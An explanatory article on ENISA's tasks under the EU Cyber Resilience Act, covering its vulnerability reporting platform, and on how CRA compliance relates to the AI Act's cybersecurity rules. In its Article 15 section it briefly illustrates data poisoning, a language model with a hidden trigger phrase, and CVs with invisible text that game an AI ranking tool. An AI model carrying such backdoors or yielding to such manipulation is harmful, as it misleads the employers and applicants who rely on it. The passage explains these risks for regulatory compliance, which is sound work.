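# Juhan Lepassaar and ENISA's role under the Cyber Resilience Act, with its link to the AI Act

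## What does the Cyber Resilience Act ask of ENISA, and who is Juhan Lepassaar?

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) is the EU's expert body for the security of networks, software and connected devices. Juhan Lepassaar, an Estonian official, has been its Executive Director since October 2019. ENISA has traditionally advised governments and helped them coordinate. Under the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, it now also runs an online platform where manufacturers that sell connected products in Europe must report flaws in those products when they learn that attackers are exploiting them.

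### The products, the duties and the dates

Before the CRA, no EU law set general security requirements for hardware and software. According to the CRA's preamble, legislators wanted to fix two problems: products have many vulnerabilities that manufacturers patch inconsistently, and buyers lack the information to choose safer products.

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", meaning any software or hardware product, including the remote data processing it needs to perform one of its functions. Such a product is covered if its intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network, and if it is supplied on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission's July 2026 announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, gives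 baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs as examples. The cloud service through which an owner controls a smart-home device counts as part of the product, but a website that does not support the product's functions does not.

The CRA excludes medical devices, cars, certified aviation products and marine equipment because other EU rules govern them. It also excludes identical spare parts and anything made exclusively for defence or national security. Free and open-source software falls under the full rules only if its maker monetises it. Lighter rules apply to "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that sustain open-source projects on which commercial products rely.

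Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets the product under its own name, even if another firm built it. Importers and distributors have to check that the manufacturer has met its duties, and an importer that puts its own brand on a product takes on the manufacturer's duties.

Annex I contains the essential cybersecurity requirements. Under Part I, which covers the product itself, the manufacturer must assess the risks and then meet whichever of thirteen requirements apply. Among other things, the product must ship without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, keep out unauthorised users, protect the data it holds, and keep performing its essential functions after an incident. Most of the requirements specify an outcome, and the manufacturer chooses how to achieve it. Under Part II, which covers vulnerability handling, the manufacturer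 must keep a software bill of materials (a machine-readable inventory of the components in its software), test the product regularly, fix flaws without delay and, as a rule, supply free security updates. These duties last for a support period of at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter.

Before sale, the manufacturer has to show in a conformity assessment that the product meets these requirements. It can assess ordinary products itself. Stricter procedures apply to the "important" products in Annex III, such as password managers, operating systems, routers and firewalls, and to the "critical" ones in Annex IV, such as smartcards and smart meter gateways. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised, may have to examine these products.

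The CRA entered into force on 10 December 2024 but applies in stages. The rules on notified bodies have applied since 11 June 2026 and the manufacturers' duty to report since 11 September 2026. The rest, including the security requirements in Annex I, applies from 11 December 2027. A product that reaches the market before that date has to meet Annex I only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but its manufacturer must already report exploited vulnerabilities in it. ENISA is therefore receiving reports about a large stock of older products, many of which will never have to meet the security requirements.

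Member states set the penalties, within ceilings in Article 64. The maximum for breaching Annex I or the manufacturer's main duties, including reporting, is €15 million or, for a company, 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Lesser breaches carry lower ceilings. Microenterprises and small enterprises face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline for a first warning, and open-source stewards face no fines at all. As first published, the exemption for small firms mistakenly covered the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article, which left out the fine for late reporting in paragraph 2. A corrigendum in the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) changes the 3 to a 2. Article 64 is not on the list of provisions that apply early, so on a literal reading its ceilings take effect only in December 2027, fifteen months after the reporting duty.

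Some of these products are also AI systems, which are covered by the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 6 of the AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk, broadly, if they serve as safety components in regulated products such as machinery, or if they are used for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants. High-risk systems must meet strict requirements, including those in Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company that sells a networked high-risk system could face two sets of security requirements for one product, but Article 12 of the CRA lets compliance with the CRA count, under certain conditions, towards compliance with the AI Act.

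### An agency without enforcement powers, and its director

ENISA dates from 2004 and is based in Athens, according to Estonian World's *Estonian Juhan Lepassaar to become the EU’s new cybersecurity boss*, a news report on his selection. Its tasks include helping member states respond to large cross-border cyber incidents. Under the CRA, the regulators are national market surveillance authorities, not ENISA. Each member state designates one or more of these authorities, which investigate products and can order a manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall them. Depending on national law, the authorities or the courts impose fines. The Commission can act at EU level in urgent cases, if a risky product remains non-compliant and the national authorities have taken no effective measures. The authorities' coordination group, chaired by Germany's cybersecurity office, the BSI, was operational by June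 2026, according to the European Commission's *Minutes 5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026). That expert group brings together companies, associations, independent experts and national authorities to advise the Commission on the CRA.

Lepassaar took office as ENISA's executive director on 16 October 2019. He manages the agency and performs his duties independently, according to the job description in ENISA's *The Executive Director*. ENISA's *Curriculum Vitae* for him lists his work from 2008 to 2013 as Director for EU affairs at Estonia's Government Office and EU adviser to the prime minister. He then joined the Commission, first in the cabinet of the transport commissioner, Siim Kallas, and from 2014 as head of cabinet to Andrus Ansip, the vice-president responsible for the Digital Single Market. As Ansip's head of cabinet, he led the preparation and negotiation of the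 Cybersecurity Act. That law had just given ENISA a permanent mandate, according to the agency's *The EU Agency for Cybersecurity welcomes its new Executive Director*, published the day he started.

As head of ENISA, Lepassaar is responsible for keeping the CRA's reporting platform running. He does not decide what the regulation requires or whom authorities fine under it, and his public remarks on readiness have no legal force.

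### The tasks in the regulation

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets out ENISA's tasks mostly in Articles 16 and 17 and in the chapter on market surveillance. The largest is the single reporting platform, which Article 16(1) requires ENISA to establish and run day to day. ENISA must also secure the platform and report any security incident affecting it to the Commission and the network of national CSIRTs (computer security incident response teams). A manufacturer files one report on the platform, which goes to the coordinating CSIRT, normally the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment, and in most cases to ENISA at the same time. ENISA hired a contractor through a public tender to help develop the platform, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting obligations. The platform opened on 11 September 2026, and ENISA's *Single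 Reporting Platform (SRP)* page records an upgrade to version 1.3 on 4 November.

ENISA's description of its helpdesk role differs from the law. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (version of 15 October 2026) list a helpdesk "especially for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises) among the agency's responsibilities. However, Article 17(6) requires the coordinating CSIRTs to provide helpdesk support and does not mention ENISA. The article does not prevent ENISA from answering questions about a platform it operates, and the same document describes the CSIRTs as giving support alongside the agency. But a small manufacturer that gets no answer can point to a legal duty only for the national CSIRT.

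Article 17(5) links the reports to the European Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of publicly known flaws based on the NIS2 Directive, the EU's 2022 law on the cybersecurity of important organisations. ENISA must add a reported vulnerability to the database once a fix or another mitigating measure is available, but only if the flaw is publicly known and the manufacturer agrees. After a notification, ENISA may ask the manufacturer whether and when it can publish. It can also help assign the flaw a number in CVE, the worldwide system of identifiers for vulnerabilities. The manufacturer's power to refuse will matter less from December 2027, when Annex I will require manufacturers to disclose the vulnerabilities they have fixed. Even then, in justified cases, a manufacturer may wait until users have had a chance to install the patch.

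ENISA must also use the notifications to prepare a technical report every 24 months on emerging risks in products with digital elements (Article 17(3)). It submits the report to the Cooperation Group, a forum of national authorities under NIS2, and includes the relevant findings in its general report on the state of cybersecurity in the Union. The first technical report is due by 11 September 2028. The Commission must report to the European Parliament and the Council by the same date on how effective the platform has been.

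ENISA's technical support to market surveillance is spread over several articles, and in each of them someone else takes the decision.

| CRA article | What ENISA contributes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 52(5) | Technical advice, and analysis of whether a product complies, on request | National authorities |
| 52(10) | Support for guidance to companies, where appropriate | National authorities |
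| 56 | Information on risky products that may not comply; analysis, on request, when the Commission evaluates one itself | Commission |
| 57 | The same for products that comply but still pose a significant risk | National authorities or the Commission |
| 59(2) | Proposals for joint checks where non-compliance may extend across several member states | National authorities |
| 60(3) | Proposals for "sweeps", simultaneous checks on a category of product | National authorities |

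Articles 59 and 60 matter most in practice because they let ENISA act without waiting for a request. If the notifications showed, for instance, that one type of router repeatedly appeared among exploited products, ENISA could identify it as a candidate for a sweep and would then have to propose one, though the authorities could decline. ENISA comes closest to having authority over a company under Articles 56 and 57, which require manufacturers to cooperate with it, as necessary, while the Commission evaluates their product.

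### The support work that ENISA has added

Alongside these tasks, ENISA has produced non-binding practical advice, mostly for small manufacturers. The Commission is responsible under Article 26 for guidance on what the CRA means, and ENISA refers questions of legal interpretation to the Commission's documents.

By June 2026 the agency had issued two technical advisories. One covers package managers, the tools developers use to fetch software components written by others. The other, on secure update mechanisms, was a draft open for comment until 10 July. OpenSSF's *Updates from Europe* (2026), a bulletin from the Open Source Security Foundation, described it as helping micro, small and medium-sized manufacturers understand common threats to updates and put practical controls in place. A secure-by-design playbook was also out in draft. ENISA told the expert group that it planned more advisories,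 for example on vulnerability reporting, and a reference design for software bills of materials. The reception was mixed, and the European Commission's minutes record that participants asked for working tools and templates instead of general guidelines and warned against duplicating EU-funded projects.

ENISA's paper on the competence of notified bodies is meant for the national authorities that decide whether a laboratory qualifies as one. It appeared in the week the CRA's rules on those bodies began to apply. Article 39 requires assessors to have sound technical training and "appropriate knowledge" of Annex I, which leaves much for those authorities to judge. Member states are to have enough notified bodies in place by the end of 2026.

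The agency's most technical contribution is a study of the EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Many makers of smartcards and similar hardware already go through Common Criteria evaluation and would like to avoid proving the same things twice. The study compares the scheme with the CRA and proposes ways for one certificate to cover both. *New ENISA report*, a post on an Eclipse Foundation mailing list about regulatory compliance, reproduces the agency's description of the study. ENISA calls the analysis exploratory and attributes its conclusions to the authors alone. It adds that a presumption of conformity, under which authorities would accept that a certified product meets the CRA's requirements, needs a formal legal act under Article 27(9). Only the Commission can adopt such an act. In June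 2026 it was still refining the conditions, and some members of the expert group wanted to know what would happen to a product whose certificate was later withdrawn.

The same description presents EUCC certification as optional, even for important and critical products. However, Article 8 allows the Commission to require a European cybersecurity certificate for critical products.

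## How does the single reporting platform work?

Manufacturers must use the platform to report both exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. ENISA's glossary of the platform's fields gives malicious code that ran through a product's update service as an example of an incident. Article 14 of the CRA requires three reports for either kind of event: an early warning within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report later.

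### When the clock starts

A firm must report a flaw once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission, not merely when it learns that the flaw exists. If the flaw is in a component that another company wrote, the maker of the final product must report once it confirms that the problem affects that product, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a guidance page from Ireland's national cybersecurity centre (NCSC Ireland).

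Firms that knew before 11 September 2026 that a vulnerability was being exploited do not have to report it retrospectively. A firm that learns of the exploitation on or after that date has to report it, even if it has known about the vulnerability itself for five years. ENISA attributes the exemption to the Commission's FAQ. As ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) points out, Article 14 itself contains no such exemption, so a firm that relies on it is relying on guidance.

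The reports do not go into a public register, so a dispute over when a firm became aware would depend on its own records, such as support tickets and emails. ComplexDiscovery adds that an authority could compare those records with the public catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which held 1,695 dated entries on 4 September. An entry would make it harder for a manufacturer to defend a claim that it became aware late, though it would not prove that the manufacturer knew.

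### Choosing a CSIRT and registering

The firm has to work out for itself which national CSIRT should receive the report. Under Article 14(7), the main establishment that normally settles this is the place where the firm predominantly takes decisions about the cybersecurity of its products. If the firm cannot determine that place, it uses the member state where its establishment with the most employees is located. A firm with no main establishment in the EU goes down the following list and stops at the first entry that applies:

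1. the member state where its authorised representative acts for the largest number of its products;
2. the member state where an importer places the largest number of its products on the market;
3. the member state where a distributor makes the largest number of its products available;
4. the member state with the most users of its products.

A US company that sells downloads directly to Europeans, with no representative, importer or distributor, would therefore report in the country where it has the most users. If it picks the wrong CSIRT, its notification may become invalid, and it would then have to file again with the right one.

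To file a notification, a manufacturer's employee or other representative needs a personal account with multi-factor authentication on EU Login, the EU institutions' sign-in system. Each manufacturer has one primary representative, who can invite up to 20 secondary ones. The coordinating CSIRT checks that these people act for the company, but they can file up to 20 notifications while the check is pending.

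ENISA advises firms to register only when they have something to report, to avoid overloading the CSIRTs with checks. ComplexDiscovery considers this sensible for the national teams but awkward for a company registering for the first time with a 24-hour deadline running. A firm can avoid part of the problem by creating EU Login accounts in advance. Only the person who wrote a saved draft can see it, so a colleague who takes over at night cannot open it.

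### The deadlines in a worked example

Suppose a router manufacturer learns at 09:00 on Monday 5 October 2026 that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of its models. It sends the early warning at 11:00 the same day and releases a fix on Thursday 15 October.

| Report | Legal deadline | How the deadline is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Tuesday 6 October, 09:00 | 24 hours after awareness |
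| 72-hour notification | Thursday 8 October, 09:00 | 72 hours after awareness |
| Final report | Thursday 29 October | 14 days after the fix became available |

These are outer limits, because the first two reports are due "without undue delay". The final report's deadline depends on when a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available, and a workaround can be a mitigating measure. If the firm had published an effective workaround on Friday 9 October, the final report could be due on 23 October.

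For a severe incident the first two deadlines would be the same, but the final report would be due one month after the firm submitted its 72-hour notification. If it submitted that notification on 8 October, it would have until 8 November.

In the short early warning, the firm names the product and the affected versions, summarises what has happened and, if it knows, lists the member states where the product is on sale. In the 72-hour notification, it describes the vulnerability and the exploit in general terms, along with the measures it has taken and those that users can take. The final report fully describes the flaw's severity and impact, and gives the date of the fix and any available information about the attacker. After that, the firm can no longer edit the file. Article 14 also requires the firm to inform affected users, which the platform does not do for it.

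The platform displays a countdown to the second deadline, but the countdown is wrong in most cases. ENISA explained in its FAQ of 15 October 2026 that the platform sets the due time at 48 hours after the firm submits the early warning. The actual deadline is 72 hours after the firm becomes aware, so the countdown is right only if the firm submits the warning exactly 24 hours after becoming aware. The router manufacturer filed at hour 2, so its countdown runs out at hour 50, at 11:00 on Wednesday. The platform would then show the notification as overdue although the firm would still have 22 hours left.

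The counter can also show a due time that is too late. If a firm sent its early warning at hour 30, six hours late, the counter would show a due time of hour 78, six hours after the legal deadline. ENISA says the counters, which also trigger reminder emails, do not replace the deadlines in Article 14. A firm should therefore calculate its own deadlines from the time it became aware.

ENISA plans to start the counter at the time of awareness in "a future release". The initial form for vulnerabilities had no field for that time, but according to the glossary of 5 September, the next release would add one. ENISA has since upgraded the platform at least twice. It reported that version 1.2.1, on 20 October, changed how primary representatives invite secondary ones. When ENISA announced version 1.3 on 4 November, it said only that it was updating the documentation to reflect the changes. It did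 not say whether it had corrected the counter, so the firm in the example may still see the false warning today.

### Who sees the report

When the firm submits its early warning, the coordinating CSIRT and ENISA each receive an email and an alert, so in the example both can read it from shortly after 11:00 on Monday. At each of the three stages, CSIRTs in other countries where the product is on sale receive the report only after the coordinating CSIRT has forwarded it manually, according to ENISA's *CRA SRP Guidance*. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, however, describes the information as going "automatically" to the other national CSIRTs too.

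Under Article 16(2), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024), the coordinating CSIRT must forward the report "without delay", but the CRA sets no limit in hours. If that CSIRT is slow, a country where thousands of people use the router can learn of the attack long after the manufacturer has met its 24-hour deadline. The CSIRTs must also give their national market surveillance authorities the information those authorities need to enforce the CRA.

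### When a report can be held back

One set of rules lets the coordinating CSIRT delay forwarding a report to other CSIRTs, and a separate set limits what ENISA receives. ENISA's FAQ discusses both under the heading of "particularly exceptional circumstances", but that term applies only to the limits on ENISA.

The conditions for delaying a report to other CSIRTs are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026). The coordinating CSIRT may wait if the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, if restrictions on how recipients handle the information would not be enough, and if at least one of these conditions applies:

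- The manufacturer expects to provide a fix or other effective measure within 72 hours. If it does not, the CSIRT must forward the report.
- The report contains enough information for someone to build a working exploit.
- The CSIRT can share part of the report, and that part is enough for the others to protect their countries.
- The CSIRT learned of the flaw while acting as an intermediary in coordinated disclosure, a process in which a researcher and a manufacturer agree when to publish.

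The coordinating CSIRT may also withhold a report from a particular CSIRT that has suffered a security incident or seems unable to keep the information confidential. It may stop forwarding reports through the platform if an incident casts doubt on the platform's confidentiality. Each delay must last no longer than strictly necessary, and the coordinating CSIRT must immediately tell ENISA about the delay, the reason for it, and when it expects to forward the report. ENISA keeps its access throughout the delay.

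ENISA's access is limited only if the manufacturer indicates, in the 72-hour notification of an exploited vulnerability, that one of the three particularly exceptional circumstances in Article 16(2) applies:

- As far as anyone knows, attackers have exploited the flaw only in the member state of the coordinating CSIRT.
- Sharing the information immediately would probably reveal something contrary to that state's essential interests.
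- Sharing it further would itself create an imminent high cybersecurity risk.

ENISA then learns that the manufacturer has filed a notification and raised security grounds, along with general information about the product and the type of exploit. It sees the rest only once the coordinating CSIRT releases it. If the initial information suggests a systemic risk to the internal market, ENISA must recommend that the CSIRT share the full notification, but cannot force it to. ENISA's guidance leaves the decision on sharing to the CSIRT, and the manufacturer can add a justification to help it decide.

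Invoking one of these circumstances keeps less from ENISA than it might seem to, because the agency has already received the early warning in full. In the example, it would have known the router's model, the affected versions and the firm's summary of the attack since Monday. Recital 2 of the delegated regulation limits the restriction to the 72-hour notification, but according to ENISA's guidance, the agency does not automatically receive the final report either once a manufacturer has invoked one of the circumstances.

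### Is it dangerous to collect unpatched flaws in one place?

Security experts objected to this design in an open letter of 3 October 2023, while the CRA was still a proposal. The letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), was addressed to Commissioner Thierry Breton, the Spanish state secretary Carme Artigas Brugal and the European Parliament's rapporteur, Nicola Danti. The EFF, a US digital-rights group that signed it, counted 56 experts from organisations including Google, Citizen Lab and Trend Micro.

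The letter argued that a 24-hour rule would give dozens of government agencies a real-time database of software with unpatched flaws. Criminals or foreign states would want to break into it, and intruders have stolen vulnerabilities from some of the world's best-protected institutions before. The signatories thought that leaving out technical details would not solve the problem, because a skilled attacker who knows that a flaw exists can often find it. They also feared that governments would use the reports for surveillance or intelligence, since the proposal did not forbid this and almost no member state had transparent oversight. They warned that manufacturers might become less willing to hear from security researchers if each disclosure triggered notifications to governments.

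They asked legislators to delete the duty or change it. Their proposed changes included a ban on offensive use, an exemption for good-faith research, and reporting only after a fix was public. The adopted definition largely meets the request on research, because it covers only exploitation by a malicious actor. However, manufacturers must still report within 24 hours of learning of such exploitation, usually before a fix exists.

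One reply to the letter is that the duty covers only flaws that at least one attacker already exploits, so a report does not reveal something only the manufacturer knew, and it can help other countries protect themselves. But a flaw that one group exploits quietly becomes more dangerous when many groups can exploit it. The Commission accepts a version of this point in the delegated regulation, noting that in rare cases a notification could enable even low-skilled attackers to build an exploit.

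The CRA protects the reported information mainly by limiting who receives it. Besides the rules on delay, Article 16 requires ENISA to agree security specifications with the CSIRTs, under which information about an unpatched flaw goes only to those who need to know. ENISA also had the platform tested. The European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026) records security testing by an outside contractor, the national CSIRTs and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' own cybersecurity service. AISLE (2026), a security company, said in a press release that it had completed an AI-based review of the platform's code.

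These safeguards address theft better than misuse, but a thief who reached the platform would still find at least an early warning about every reported flaw, because the coordinating CSIRT and ENISA hold those warnings there. The power to stop sharing after a breach doesn't protect information the intruder has already copied. National teams may be a weaker point than the platform. The delegated regulation lists outdated software and serious resource constraints as reasons to doubt a CSIRT's ability to keep information confidential. The CSIRT that first receives a report can withhold it from another CSIRT on those grounds only if it knows about the other's problem.

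Article 16 does not ban the use of reported flaws for intelligence or offensive purposes, and it creates no independent oversight of what CSIRTs do with them. The exception for a state's "essential interests" could make misuse by states harder to detect, because ENISA would see too little of the notification to tell whether a government was keeping a flaw quiet for good defensive reasons or to exploit it. There is no evidence that any government has used the exception this way. The experts asked for an explicit ban, which would have addressed the risk directly, but legislators did not adopt it.

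Some practitioners have the opposite worry, that too much will stay secret. In the podcast episode *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson*, Bressers (2026) argued that embargoes should end once attackers are exploiting a product, because users can benefit from workarounds and signs of compromise even before a patch is ready. His objection is compatible with the 2023 letter's concern about what governments learn, because a manufacturer could warn its customers promptly and still send few technical details to the authorities.

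### The launch and what was missing

The platform opened on time, although ENISA had still not published its web address six days earlier. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes the main gaps in the first release.

The platform has no API through which a company's own software could submit reports, so someone has to type each notification into a web form. This mainly burdens large vendors with many products. In June, ENISA told the Commission's expert group that it was evaluating an API for national platforms and might consider one for manufacturers once usage showed whether there was a business case.

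Voluntary reporting was also missing. Article 15 of the CRA allows anyone to report vulnerabilities, threats and near misses, including flaws nobody has exploited yet. ComplexDiscovery reported that ENISA's tender for the platform, worth up to €11 million over four years, included this function in the initial implementation. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the regulation, ENISA said in its July FAQ that the function would come after 11 September, then, in the September version, moved it to a later phase with no date. For now, a researcher who finds a flaw has to contact a national CSIRT directly.

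The third gap is that the platform was still available only in English in mid-October, though ENISA was reviewing whether to add other languages. ENISA has translated the factsheet into the other 23 official EU languages, which helps small manufacturers understand the duty but doesn't help them fill in the form.

If the platform goes down, manufacturers have no other way to meet the reporting obligation. ENISA tells them to wait until the platform is available again and then file. In urgent cases they may contact their CSIRT first, but they must still report through the platform afterwards. ENISA does not say whether an outage extends the 24-hour deadline, so a firm in that position would be wise to keep evidence that it tried to file.

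ENISA's public pages on the platform give no figures for reports received since the launch or for outages. Readers therefore cannot tell from these pages how many manufacturers are complying, how quickly CSIRTs forward reports, or how often manufacturers invoke the exceptional circumstances.

### One entry point for several laws

The platform covers only the CRA, but a single attack can trigger reporting duties under several laws. A bank's software supplier, for example, might also have to report under NIS2, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if personal data leaked, or under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. The AI Act separately requires incident reports for high-risk systems. Each law has its own thresholds and deadlines. In recital 72, the CRA's legislators encouraged member states to consider national entry points that would combine these reports.

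The Commission has since proposed an EU-wide "single-entry point" as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. ENISA would run it, and organisations could use it to file incident reports required by the GDPR, NIS2, DORA, the CRA and other laws, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of a European Parliament briefing. Companies would file reports centrally but remain in direct contact with national regulators. Tar and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform* that member states would also have a formal role in its design and oversight. If the proposal goes ahead, ENISA will have to protect a wider range of sensitive reports, which will make the security of its systems more important.

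The single-entry point is not yet law. Six member states, including France and Germany, circulated a joint paper on it in March 2026 (Council of the EU, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*, 2026). On 21 October the member states agreed their negotiating position on the package (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position includes a new approach to reporting cybersecurity and data incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Council, the Parliament and the Commission will next negotiate a final text in trilogue (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until that text takes effect, manufacturers must file their CRA reports on the existing platform and make any other reports separately.

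## When does meeting the Cyber Resilience Act satisfy the AI Act?

Article 12 of the CRA helps with only one of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, the one on cybersecurity. A company that relies on it still has to meet the others, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, repeated the rule in Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it more visible. Recital 19 of the omnibus adds that the relationship between the two laws should stay the same.

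### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity means resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change the system's use, outputs or performance.

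The article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, names several attacks specific to AI. Software that ranks job applications shows how each could work:

- **Data poisoning:** the attacker manipulates the data from which the model learns, for instance by planting fake records in which everyone from one college was a successful hire.
- **Model poisoning:** the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that the developer builds on, such as a downloaded language model with a hidden trigger phrase.
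- **Adversarial examples, or model evasion:** the attacker designs an input to make the model err, such as a CV with invisible text that pushes it to the top of the ranking.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** the attacker extracts information the model should not reveal, for example by querying it until it discloses details of past applicants. Article 15 does not define this term, but researchers usually also include copying the model itself.

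Article 15 requires providers, the AI Act's term for the companies responsible for AI systems, to take measures against these attacks "where appropriate". The measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks, but the article sets no fixed threshold for them to meet.

### What Article 12 of the CRA provides

Under the first paragraph of Article 12, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), a high-risk AI system that falls within the CRA's scope counts as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets three conditions:

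1. The product meets the essential cybersecurity requirements in Part I of Annex I.
2. The manufacturer's processes meet the vulnerability-handling requirements in Part II.
3. The EU declaration of conformity issued under the CRA demonstrates that the product achieves the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The third condition greatly limits the rule's benefit. A manufacturer can't ignore Article 15 just because it meets Annex I, since its declaration has to show that the product reaches the level of cybersecurity Article 15 requires. The rule mostly reduces procedure and paperwork, and the manufacturer still has to do the security work.

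The CRA already requires a cybersecurity risk assessment. Under Recital 51, the assessment for a high-risk AI system should consider attempts by outsiders to alter the system's behaviour, including through data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Where relevant, it should also consider risks to fundamental rights, which an ordinary product-security assessment might leave out.

Meeting the CRA does not satisfy the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements, because the CRA does not regulate either. Recruitment software can be very hard to hack and still rank candidates badly. The border between robustness and cybersecurity is less clear. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe machine-learning research in which robustness covers unwanted changes in a model's output whether or not an adversary caused them. The AI Act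 separates adversarial causes from other causes. If glare makes a camera misidentify someone, that is a robustness problem, but if the person wears glasses printed with a pattern designed to fool the camera, it is a cybersecurity problem. One test programme might cover both, but the CRA's Article 12 helps only with the cybersecurity requirements.

Under the second paragraph, the AI Act's conformity assessment procedure (Article 43) generally also covers the CRA's requirements. If that procedure involves a notified body authorised under the AI Act, the body may also check the product against Annex I of the CRA, provided the authorities have verified that the body meets the CRA's criteria for notified bodies.

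The third paragraph makes an exception so that the AI Act's procedure doesn't weaken checks on sensitive products. The exception applies if the AI Act would let the provider assess its own product but the CRA would require an outside assessment or a European cybersecurity certificate because the product is "important" or "critical". The CRA's procedure then applies to the CRA's cybersecurity requirements, and the provider assesses everything else itself under the AI Act.

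The fourth paragraph lets these manufacturers join AI regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision before launch. Under the AI omnibus, each member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027.

### Three products and an online service

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, and recruitment appears in point 4 of the AI Act's Annex III. The AI Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, which includes software that scores applicants. If the customer installs the software and it connects to a network, it is also a product with digital elements under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). It does not match anything in the CRA's lists of important and critical products.

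The simplest case is an AI system listed in points 2 to 8 of the AI Act's Annex III. The provider uses internal control, which is self-assessment without a notified body, as the table of procedures in *EU AI Act conformity assessment* shows. Article 12 of the CRA extends that self-assessment to the CRA's requirements, so the provider can carry out one assessment and keep one set of technical documentation for both laws.

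The CRA's Annex III lists access control readers, including biometric ones, in class I, the lower of its two classes of important products. Most such readers are not high-risk under the AI Act. A fingerprint reader that only confirms an employee's claimed identity falls outside the AI Act's category of remote biometric identification, and recital 17 excludes systems used solely to give people secure access to premises. Only the CRA applies to these readers, and its Article 12 is irrelevant to them.

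Suppose instead that an entry system also compares the face of everyone who walks past with a list of barred visitors. That function is remote biometric identification, so the system is high-risk, and it could still be an important product if access control is its core function. The procedure then depends on which harmonised standards the manufacturer has applied:

| AI Act standards | CRA standards | Who assesses the product |
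|---|---|---|
| Applied in full | Applied in full | The provider can assess itself under both laws |
| Applied in full | Missing, or applied only in part | The provider assesses itself under the AI Act, but a CRA notified body checks the CRA's cybersecurity requirements |
| Missing, or applied only in part | Either | An AI Act notified body checks the product under both laws |

The first two rows assume that the provider chooses self-assessment, since Article 43 also lets it choose a notified body. The situation in the bottom row may be common at first, because late standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body under the AI Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*.

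Software that looks for tumours in scans is high-risk under the AI Act if EU medical-device law requires a notified body to assess it, as it usually does for diagnostic software. But the CRA excludes medical devices, and its Article 12 covers only products within the CRA's scope. The manufacturer therefore has to demonstrate compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act directly, as part of its medical-device assessment. It can build on its work under the Medical Devices Regulation, which has its own cybersecurity requirements (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The AI omnibus also requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where equivalent rules in such sector laws can limit the AI Act's requirements, which might give device makers some similar relief.

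Machinery is within the CRA's scope, but the AI omnibus moved it to the part of the AI Act's Annex I whose products are exempt from most of the Act, including Article 15. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Article 12 of the CRA refers only to Article 15 of the AI Act, so whether CRA compliance will count towards the new machinery requirements depends on how the Commission drafts them.

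The AI Act applies to recruitment software whether customers install it or use it in a browser. The CRA normally does not apply to an online service that comes without a product. A provider with a browser-only tool therefore cannot use Article 12 of the CRA and has to show compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act directly, though it can still assess itself.

If the provider adds an app that customers install, the app is a product. The model on the provider's servers counts as part of that product if the app needs the model to perform one of its functions and the provider developed the model or is responsible for its development. A model that another company independently developed and hosts seems to fall outside this definition. The app's manufacturer would then have to demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires for a system whose most exposed component it does not control.

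### Does product security cover attacks on models?

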